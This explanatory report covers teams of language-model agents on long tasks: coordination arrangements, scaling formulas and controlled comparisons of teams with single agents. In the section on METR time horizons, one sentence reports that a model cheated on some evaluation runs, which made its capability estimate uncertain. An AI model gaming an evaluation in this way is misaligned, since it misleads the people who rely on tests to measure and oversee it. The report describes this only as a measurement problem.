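# Teams of AI agents on long tasks: forecasts, coordination problems and risks

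## What does it mean for many model instances to work on one task?

An agent team is a group of running copies of a language model that work on the same task and can affect one another's work. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a system that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people use one copy to answer one question. Developers now also run tens, hundreds or thousands of copies on a single project, such as a large piece of software, and leave them running for hours, days or weeks. Whether this helps depends heavily on the project.

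### One agent at work

Suppose a chain of shops wants a new accounting program within a week. The program needs a ledger, payroll, tax rules, an importer for bank statements and screens for the staff. A developer could start by giving the whole job to one agent, a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and seeing the results until the task ends.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. Developers call the ordinary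 software around the model the harness. The model only produces text, and the harness carries out the actions that text requests, such as editing a file or running a test.

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Providers usually charge by the token. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can consider at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* showed windows of about a million tokens for most leading models in November 2026.

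A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, a program of 100,000 lines would fill it before the agent had seen any error messages. The loop also keeps adding output, so work on even a small program will eventually fill the window. Codex handles this by compaction. Once the conversation passes a certain threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it.

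Workarounds like this one become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go stale as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. Any result about an agent therefore depends partly on its harness, which someone may have built around the weaknesses of an older model.

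The accounting program is a long-horizon task because it has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person days or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents' ability to do such work by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers time human experts on a set of software tasks, run each agent on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour time horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the agent runs, and the agent usually finishes sooner than the expert.

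METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how one scored the runs in which the model cheated. So in mid-2026, METR could not measure well whether a model can do a week of skilled work.

METR's definition of a long task also excludes some jobs that merely take a lot of time. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already failed. On a strict reading, the easier a job is to split among a team, the less it counts as long. The accounting program falls between these two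 cases. Work on payroll and the bank importer can proceed in parallel for a day, but both components write to the ledger, and its amounts will be inconsistent if one stores money in whole cents and the other in dollars with decimals.

### What counts as a team

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own memory of the conversation and its own work. Suppose the developer starts twenty instances on the accounting program. People use "multiple agents" for at least three different things that could happen next.

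All twenty could make independent attempts, each writing the entire program, and the developer would keep the best version. OpenAI's programming interface has long offered a small-scale version of this, in which a developer can request several answers to one prompt and OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them. The attempts never interfere with each other, but the developer has to choose among them. This is easy if a test can identify the best one and much harder with twenty complete accounting programs.

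Alternatively, the developer could assign instances to a fixed pipeline of roles, in which one designs the program, another writes it and another tests it. VentureBeat describes a two-step version from Anthropic, in which an initializer agent sets up the environment and a coding agent works in it. In a pipeline, each instance influences the ones after it, in an order the developer chose beforehand.

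In a team, any instance can affect the work of any other. For example, if the payroll instance changes the ledger and the tax instance's tests start failing, the tax instance has to find out why, and it may then change the ledger back.

Evidence for one of these setups does not carry over to the others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier evaluations of multi-agent systems used tasks that a model can answer in one go, where extra agents help because a majority vote can correct individual mistakes. That benefit comes from independent attempts, so it is weak evidence that twenty instances would write one ledger well.

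### The five arrangements

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, describe an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they share, here the folder of code and the tests. C is the communication pattern, meaning which agents can message which others. Ω is the rule for directing the work, which covers how the system combines outputs, whether a lead agent can overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. If A has only one member, the system is a single agent.

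Every agent in A runs the loop from the previous section. At step t, agent i has a history h of everything it has done and seen. It picks an action α based on h and receives an observation o = E(α). The harness then appends the pair (α, o) to the history and shortens the history if it outgrows the context window. The notation makes the observation depend only on the agent's own action. This is a fairly important simplification for a team, because a test's result also depends on what nineteen other instances did to the code in the last few minutes.

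By varying C and Ω, Kim and colleagues get five standard arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the result comes together |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | One agent does everything |
| Independent | Each worker reports to an aggregator; workers have no contact with each other | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them |
| Centralized | A lead agent with each worker; workers have no contact with each other | The lead agent assigns parts, checks them and combines them, over several rounds |
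| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | The agents debate in rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | A lead agent with each worker, plus some workers with each other | The lead agent combines the parts after limited exchange among workers |

In the independent arrangement, no worker can affect another, so it is not a team in the sense used above. It is also not quite the same as keeping the best of many attempts, because its aggregator does not pick a winner. Kim and colleagues include it as a control, because any gain it shows must come from parallel work rather than communication.

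The arrangements differ a good deal in how many model calls and messages they need. If each of n workers takes up to k steps, a single agent makes about k calls to the model, and the independent arrangement makes about nk, plus one to combine the results. The centralized arrangement, in which a lead agent runs r rounds, makes roughly rnk + r calls, and the decentralized one, with d rounds of debate, makes roughly dnk + 1. With five workers, ten steps and three rounds, the single agent makes 10 calls, the independent arrangement 51, the centralized one 153 and the decentralized one 151. The last two make almost the same number of calls, but their message traffic grows differently as agents are added. Twenty agents that all talk to each other have 190 lines of contact, compared with only 19 if one of them leads and the others talk only to it.

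Kim and colleagues also separate communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the steering of who does what. Agents can coordinate without sending each other messages, as in the project Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini set 16 instances of Anthropic's Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. There was no lead agent, and the instances had no way to message each other. Each one picked the next obvious problem and claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder. In the notation above, C is empty and all the coordination passes through E. None of the five arrangements quite fits this project, though Kim and colleagues present them only as a classification of communication patterns and treat the design of memory separately. For a project that consists mostly of shared files,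 an engineer may well learn more from the state of the files than from a diagram of who talks to whom.

### How copies differ from colleagues

Twenty instances working on one task differ from twenty programmers in an office in several ways, some of which give the instances an advantage.

Copies of a model have the same abilities, so any instance can take any part of the task, and a different instruction is enough to give it a different role. Carlini assigned one instance to merge duplicate code, another to work on documentation, and another to criticize the design as an experienced programmer might.

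Copies of one model also share blind spots because they have all had the same training, whereas in an office of twenty people, someone has probably worked in payroll and remembers what goes wrong at the end of the tax year. METR's tests, which run each agent six times per task, give some idea of how much this limits the copies. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More copies would help with the mixed third, but a seventh copy would probably also fail on the tasks where all six runs failed.

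Carlini ran into a seemingly similar problem when the team of agents tried to compile Linux. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. The task was probably a larger cause than the agents being identical, since there was only one next bug to hit. Once Carlini rearranged the job so that different agents saw failures in different files, agents running the same model fixed different bugs in parallel.

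Starting another copy of a model is cheap and involves no recruitment or notice period. Carlini's harness started a new session whenever one ended, running nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks for just under $20,000, or about $10 each.

In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic's engineers write that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Only what an earlier instance wrote down carries over. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, is a folder of files that the model can create, read, update and delete across sessions. If Tuesday's instance decides that a refund belongs to the month of the original sale but doesn't record the decision, Wednesday's instance will have to decide again, and may decide differently. Carlini found that agents spent significant time orienting themselves in each new session, and instructed them to keep extensive progress notes for the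 next instance.

Instances read and write very fast. Leading models on Artificial Analysis' list mostly produced between 50 and 140 tokens a second in November 2026, or very roughly 2,000 to 6,000 words a minute, while a good typist manages perhaps 80. The speedup on whole tasks is smaller. At their highest reasoning settings, some of these models took several minutes to begin an answer, and METR puts agents at "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. Still, an agent team uses tokens but only seconds to write notes and status reports that would take up a human team's week.

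Copies of one model may also be able to communicate without writing to each other. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets several instances of a model follow each other's progress as it happens by reading each other's internal memory, which no human team can do. This requires control over how the model runs, and the teams described above relied on ordinary text.

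### From distributed AI to language-model teams

Researchers have studied how to divide a problem among programs since about 1975, when distributed artificial intelligence emerged as a field. It drew on sociology, economics and management science, whereas the rest of AI drew on psychology. One branch studied how to break a problem up and combine the partial solutions. Another, which became the field of multi-agent systems, studied how agents with separate knowledge, and possibly separate goals, could coordinate. In some of the resulting methods, an agent announces a job, agents that can do it submit bids, and the parties agree on a contract. All of this work relied on messages in fixed formats. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents instead learn to act together through trial and reward. This is difficult because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

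With language models, agents no longer needed fixed formats because they could write to each other in ordinary sentences. Yakushev and colleagues trace the single agent's loop of thought, action and observation to work by Yao and colleagues in 2023. In CAMEL, a system from the same year, language-model agents talk a task through together. Other groups made copies of a model debate their answers or pass work along a set workflow. Some early researchers assumed that more agents were better. Kim and colleagues recount that by 2025, others had found that the benefit of adding agents shrank as the underlying models improved, and that a single strong model often matched or outperformed a team.

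Even so, teams kept growing. An example of a centralized run in Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper has three workers. The team Carlini described on February 5, 2026 had 16. Later that year, developers were running teams of hundreds or thousands.

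## How much can a task gain from being split up, in principle?

Splitting a task among agents can raise the chance that one of them solves it, reduce how much each agent must keep in its context window, and get the task done sooner. Fairly simple formulas give the size and limit of each gain. Computer scientists and project managers worked out most of these formulas long before language models existed, and some of the results for a team of a thousand are discouraging.

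### More attempts

Suppose one agent solves a problem with probability p. If k agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, ten tries give about 10%, 100 tries about 63%, and 1,000 tries more than 99.99%. Researchers call this figure coverage.

Calculating the gain from repeated tries using only the average solve rate is too optimistic when problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model, had an average solve rate of 27% per try on 128 math problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries each would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Gemma-7B mostly got stuck on the same ones.

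Coverage also only measures whether at least one sample is correct, and someone still has to identify which one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage eventually passed 95%, but the accuracy of answers picked by majority vote, or by a model trained to score answers, stopped improving before 100 samples. Majority voting usually misses a correct answer that appears only once in 100 samples.

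A checker can do better than a vote, but its mistakes matter a lot. Let t be the chance that it accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a right one after k tries is

(a/b) × (1 − (1 − b)^k), where a = tp and b = tp + f(1 − p)

Here a is the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and b is the chance that the checker accepts it, right or wrong. Take p = 1% again, with a checker that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones. Wrong answers outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so about half of the answers it accepts are wrong. A hundred tries now give a 44% chance of success instead of 63%, and more tries can't raise it above about 50%. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, that maximum drops to 9%.

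Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming problems, where the usual checkers are unit tests, short programs that compare code's output with the expected output. Some of the weaker models they tested could not match a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too many of their wrong programs passed the tests. Those models are long out of date. A poor checker limits stronger models much less, and with p = 50% and the same 1% error rate, the ceiling is 99%. Software that checks formal proofs doesn't have this problem, since it accepts only valid proofs.

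*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that a checker that can judge finished outputs doesn't necessarily help choose among unfinished ones. This is a further difficulty for long tasks. For example, tests can reject a bad accounting program once it's finished, but on the first day they can't identify which of twenty ledger designs will lead to a good one.

### A smaller load on each context window

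Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of a task with five independent parts. A single agent that does them in order starts the fifth with all the text from the first four still in its context window. If each part takes 100,000 tokens, the single agent ends with 500,000 tokens in its window, while five agents that do one part each never hold more than 100,000.

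Splitting the task saves computation as well as space. Standard language models compare each token with every earlier one, so a text of L tokens needs about L²/2 comparisons. The single agent therefore needs 125 billion comparisons, while the five workers need 25 billion in total, a saving of 80%. If every part also depends on 100,000 tokens of common background, which each worker must read separately, the saving falls to 44%.

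Splitting loses some information too. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, write the share of the ideal score that a split system keeps as a product of three factors:

kept in splitting × kept in merging × kept by the workers

If these are 95%, 95% and 90%, the system keeps 81%, and splitting helps only if a single agent reading everything would keep less. The loss from splitting can be easy to overlook. For example, suppose several workers each take one piece of a long list to find the second-smallest number overall. If each reports only the second-smallest number in its piece, the answer may be left out, so each has to report its two smallest.

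Xu and colleagues prove that splitting a long enough input gives a lower loss than having a single model process it whole, provided that the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with input length and the loss per piece stays bounded. In their tests, accuracy on some tasks dropped quickly past a few tens of thousands of tokens. They used GPT-4o and other models with context windows of at most 128,000 tokens, so for current models splitting probably becomes better only at much greater lengths.

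### An earlier finish

Splitting a task does not reduce the total work. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single agent can reproduce anything a team does in about the same total number of steps, by taking each member's turn in rotation. Any speedup must therefore come from doing steps at the same time.

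Amdahl's law gives the most that this can achieve. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and the rest divides evenly among n agents, the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of a task must be done sequentially, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 agents 9.2 times and 1,000 agents 9.9 times. The speedup can't exceed 10 times, however many agents are added, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds less than the speed of one agent. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of up to five agents with this bound, and the teams mostly fell short of it.

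Real work rarely divides evenly, and when it doesn't, the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, sets a tighter limit on the speed-up. Suppose the accounting program from the previous section needs 4 hours to design the ledger, then 6 for payroll, 8 for tax rules, 5 for the bank importer and 3 for the screens, all of which can be built in parallel, and finally 4 to test everything together. One agent needs 30 hours. The longest chain runs through the tax rules and takes 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 hours, so the maximum speed-up is about 1.9. Three agents are enough to reach it, since one can do the importer and the screens in the time another spends on the tax rules, and adding a fourth would not finish the program any sooner.

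Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of up to 3.75 times here, because only 8 of the 30 hours are strictly sequential. The law assumes that the middle 22 hours can be divided equally among any number of agents. If the developer splits the tax rules in half, payroll becomes the longest part and the whole task takes 14 hours.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the finishing time depends only on the longest path, while the cost adds up over every step. Putting extra agents on the screens would therefore increase the token bill without saving any time.

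These figures leave out the overhead of splitting. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, give a rule that includes it. A group of parts is worth doing in parallel only if

sum of the parts > slowest part + re-exploration + alignment

Re-exploration is the time workers spend rediscovering what the lead agent already knew, and alignment is the time spent making their results fit together. In the example, the four middle parts add up to 22 hours and the slowest takes 8, so splitting them up saves time if the overhead is under 14 hours. If the same four parts took ten minutes each, 30 minutes of overhead would cancel the gain.

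### When more agents slow the work down

Software managers have long known that adding people can slow a project down, whereas under Amdahl's law an extra agent never does harm. *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks's book of essays on software engineering, gives Brooks's law as "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks calls this an outrageous oversimplification, but gives a worked case. Three people have four months to do a job, and the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, and dividing the job five ways instead of three wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks estimates that the product comes out as late as it would have without the new people.

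The effort of training workers grows in proportion to their number. Communication can grow much faster, because n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) note in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that this is an upper limit on the number of communication channels. Most pairs in a large team may never exchange a message.

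One way to allow for coordination is to discount every agent by a fixed amount, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) does. At 50% efficiency, ten agents count as five, and their speed-up under Amdahl's law falls from 5.3 to 3.6. A fixed discount can never make a growing team slower, though. The universal scalability law, which Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, derives from the theory of queues, can:

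speed-up = n / (1 + s(n − 1) + c·n(n − 1))

The s term covers sequential work and waiting for shared resources, such as twenty agents queuing to merge their code. The c term covers the work of keeping the agents' copies of shared information consistent, which grows with the number of pairs of agents. If c is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Otherwise the speed-up peaks at n = √((1 − s)/c) and then falls.

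For a job that would take one agent 100 hours, with s = 10%, each additional agent adds six minutes to the finishing time if c = 0.001 and 3.6 seconds if c = 0.00001.

| Agents | Speed-up, c = 0 | Speed-up, c = 0.00001 | Speed-up, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

If coordination takes six minutes per agent, the fastest team has 30 agents, and a team of 1,000 is slower than a single agent. Cutting coordination time by a factor of 100 raises the fastest team size to 300, but it raises the maximum speed-up only from 6.3 to 9.4 times, because 10% of the task must still be done sequentially.

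These values of s and c are invented for illustration. Engineers normally estimate them by fitting the formula to measurements of a particular system, and values fitted to one agent team may not hold for another task or harness. This peak is also easy to confuse with other optima. For example, Wu and colleagues found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but total tokens kept rising with team size, and neither figure measures how quickly the teams finished.

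### What makes a task easy to divide

A task divides well if its parts have few dependencies, need little shared context and are easy to check. Few dependencies keep the critical path short. When the parts need little shared context, each worker has less to read and the workers can stay consistent with less effort. Easy checking makes repeated attempts useful and stops one worker's error from spreading to the rest.

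| Task | Dependencies | Shared context | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Few, until someone merges the findings | The question and a format for notes | Easy for each source, hard for what is missing |
| Formal proof | Few, once someone has stated the intermediate results | Definitions and those statements | Automatic and reliable |
| Large program | Many, often through a few central files | Data formats and interfaces | Tests, which miss some faults |
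| Sequential plan | Every step depends on earlier ones | Everything decided so far | Often possible only at the end |

A literature search comes closest to the ideal. Gunther lists parallel text search among the tasks that involve no queuing and no work to keep data consistent, since readers don't change what they read. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that looking up one fact in a divided text takes only a constant amount of communication, because the agent that has the fact reports it. Dividing the text saves no time in their model, since a single agent could find the fact in one step if the text fitted in its context window. But dividing the search would save a good deal of time if a single agent would otherwise have to fetch and open 1,000 papers one by one.

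Some tasks with a running state also split well. To total a million transactions, 1,000 agents can each add up 1,000 of them, then merge the subtotals in pairs over ten more rounds. This takes roughly 1,010 sequential steps instead of a million. It works because agents can combine two subtotals without going back to the individual transactions.

In a formal proof, finding the right intermediate results is the hard part to divide among agents. Once someone has stated them precisely, different agents can prove them without knowing how the others prove theirs. Hundreds of agents can also try to prove the same one, because the proof checker will identify any valid proof. But if one of the statements is false, all the work that relied on it is wasted.

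A large program has dependencies everywhere, but they are uneven. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, treat a program as a network of files and look for the division that minimizes

critical-path time + α × (dependencies that cross between agents)

where α sets how much the crossings count. Large groups of files keep related work with one agent but make that agent's queue longer. Small groups do the reverse. Their method gives each file that many others depend on, such as one that defines how to store money, to an agent of its own. It gives the files that depend on nearly everything to a single agent that puts the program together. In their tests this ran up to 2.1 times as fast as working in sequence, on projects that averaged 12 files or fewer, far smaller than the programs that teams of hundreds write.

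A plan for moving the shops from their old accounting program to the new one is much harder to split up. The date of the switch depends on when the old records have been cleaned up, and staff training depends on the date. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues study a simple version of this problem, using questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" An agent must find the friend before any agent can look up the boss. In the worst case, a chain of k lookups takes about k rounds, however many agents work on it. Kim and colleagues found that every team arrangement they tried did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on sequential planning.

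Nobody knows what share of useful work is easy to divide. Epoch AI, a research group, calls this an open problem but believes most economically relevant tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context. The evidence above suggests that how easily a task divides depends a lot on who splits it, since the same program can have a short or long critical path depending on how someone groups its files.

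### Do laws about processors and offices apply to agents?

In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng accepts that dividing work among agents is hard but argues that falling token prices make it worthwhile. He expects the number of agents that can work productively in parallel to be "very high." There are two good reasons to think the older laws are too pessimistic about this.

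Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Gustafson's law instead lets the work grow with the team, and gives a speed-up of s + (1 − s)n. With 10% sequential work and 1,000 agents, that is 900 instead of 9.9. The 9.9 applies if the shops need their program by Friday, and the 900 applies if the developer would rather spend the same week testing the program on 900 times as many past transactions. The 900 also requires that the sequential part not grow with the work. In a literature search that covers 900 times as many papers, it does grow, because whoever merges the notes has far more to read. Gunther remarks that truly linear gains have been difficult to achieve in practice.

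The other reason is that Brooks was writing about people, who take a month to train and talk slowly. Agents mostly avoid the training time. Lin and colleagues start each worker from a copy of the lead agent's conversation, so it already has the plan and the decisions so far, and they treat the work of re-exploration as negligible. Keeping the workers aligned still takes some work. The lead agent writes down shared conventions before the workers start, which would prevent one worker from storing money in cents and another in dollars, but only if the lead agent thought to specify the unit.

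Because s and c are proportions, agents that work and communicate 50 times as fast as people finish the job 50 times sooner, but the best team size stays the same. It grows only if communication takes less time relative to the work. Messages also take up space in the context window, however fast agents read them. If each of 1,000 agents sends a 100-word update to all the others, every agent receives about 133,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of a million-token window. At the GPT-6 Astra price of $10 per million tokens read, one round of updates costs the team about $1,300.

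Faster agents can make extra agents less useful. Suppose a job consists of 90 hours of agent work that divides perfectly and 10 hours of waiting for tests to run. One agent finishes in 100 hours, and adding more can at best cut that to 10. If the agents become ten times faster but the tests do not, one agent finishes in 19 hours, and adding more can still at best cut that to 10.

The objection applies least to dependencies between steps. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems need a long chain of steps however many processors work on them. In an easy Sudoku, several people could fill in different squares at once, but in a hard one each square depends on the others. The paper's argument relies on an assumption that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the hardest cases of each problem, so many everyday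 cases may still be possible to split up, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

A large team can also work on a few dependent steps at once by preparing for every possible result of the earlier ones. If each step has three possible results, one agent can start on the first step while three others work on the second, one for each result of the first, and nine work on the third. Working on six steps at once this way takes 364 agents, and working on ten takes 29,524.

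## Do teams beat a single agent at the same cost?

On most of the short tasks tested, a team does no better than a single agent given the same amount of computation, and often does worse. Teams have done clearly better on tasks that split into separate searches and on tasks with more material than fits in one context window. Most of the experiments use small teams and short tasks, so they are weak evidence of how a team of hundreds would compare with one agent over several weeks.

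### Unequal budgets

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 team in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sends workers running Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, to search the web in parallel. On an internal test of research questions, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the search among its workers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

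The team probably also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's engineers write that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem."

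This leaves two explanations for the 90.2%. A single agent with four times the tokens might have done just as well. Or it might have filled its context window before it could use them, in which case the team's advantage is that it can use more tokens. Telling these apart requires a comparison in which the team and the single agent can use the same amount of compute.

The simplest way for a single agent to use a larger budget is to answer several times and take a majority vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) compares voting with debate, using results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 pairings of a model with a test. One answer from one agent was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote on the answers those same five agents gave before reading each other's was right 74.7% of the time. The debate used more compute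 than the vote and was about three points less accurate.

*PACE* splits a team's apparent gain into two parts:

team − single run = (team − best result without communication) + (best result without communication − single run)

The first bracket is the effect of working together, and the second is the effect of spending more. Nobody knows the best possible result without communication, so researchers substitute a vote or something similar. If a vote does at least as well as the team and costs no more, there was no gain from working together. To show a gain, the team has to beat a baseline that cost at least as much.

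Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this test to nine published studies. Teams averaged 5.1 points below a baseline that combined several samples, and 1.2 points below a single agent given the same resources as the team. In 74% of these comparisons, the team was not ahead. The 1.2-point gap is the fairest of these figures, and it is close to a tie. But the nine studies are not a random sample. Six are skeptical audits, and most of the tests are questions with one short answer, where voting is much easier than on a large program.

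### When discussion lowers accuracy

If every agent receives the same question and the same documents, their messages can't contain any information about the answer that was not already there. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this argument formally. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

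I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reader of C can therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of M. Real models don't read perfectly, however, and a model that loses track of a long text might do better with a good summary. The inequality does not rule that out.

To test the argument, Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five team designs the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The tasks were questions that require linking several facts, and no agent had tools. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two tests, while a debating team averaged 38.8% and a team that worked through the steps in order averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6%, and three of the five team designs were within a point of that. The teams were well ahead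 only at 100 tokens, too few for any system to reason usefully.

Tran and Kiela also ran tests with deliberately damaged text. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the team that worked step by step overtook the single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to what an agent meets in a real search.

Discussion can also do harm because agents persuade each other of wrong answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 20% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy then moves toward

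20% / (20% + 10%) = 67%

After one round of discussion, a group that starts with half its members right improves to 55%, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. So the same discussion can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, five debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never communicated.

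Discussion can help most when agents start with different information, but only if they share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by splitting the evidence for each question among five agents, so that no agent could find the answer alone. The debating team was right 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while a single agent with all the evidence was right 93% of the time. The discussion included every agent's unique evidence on only 6% of the questions. A stronger model might share more, so this result is weak evidence about current teams.

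### The largest controlled experiment

The studies above mostly concern questions that a model can answer without acting. Kim and colleagues tested agents that use tools, in the five arrangements described earlier: single, independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. The latest version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and one of six benchmarks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement got the same instructions and tools. A single agent could take as many steps as all the members of a team combined.

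The table gives each team's result relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
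| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all the benchmarks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

Records of the runs help explain the two extremes. In the financial tasks, one worker could read the news while another read company filings and a third studied a company's operations. A single agent had to do all three in turn and covered each thinly. The planning tasks involved crafting objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one worker to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third worker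 did anything necessary.

Kim and colleagues report matching the maximum number of steps and the reasoning tokens, but centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total as single agents. They succeeded about as often (46.3% of the time, versus 46.6% for single agents) but had only about a third as many successes per token. The extra tokens make the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less convincing.

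### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 260 results to predict when a team would help. In this model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × B

where B is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at B = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, extra agents tend to help, and above it they tend to hurt. A possible reason is that an agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves few failures for a team to fix, while the cost of coordinating stays the same.

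The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases from the software and command-line benchmarks. The averages in the table fit it less well. The best team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and the centralized team did much worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored only 34.4%.

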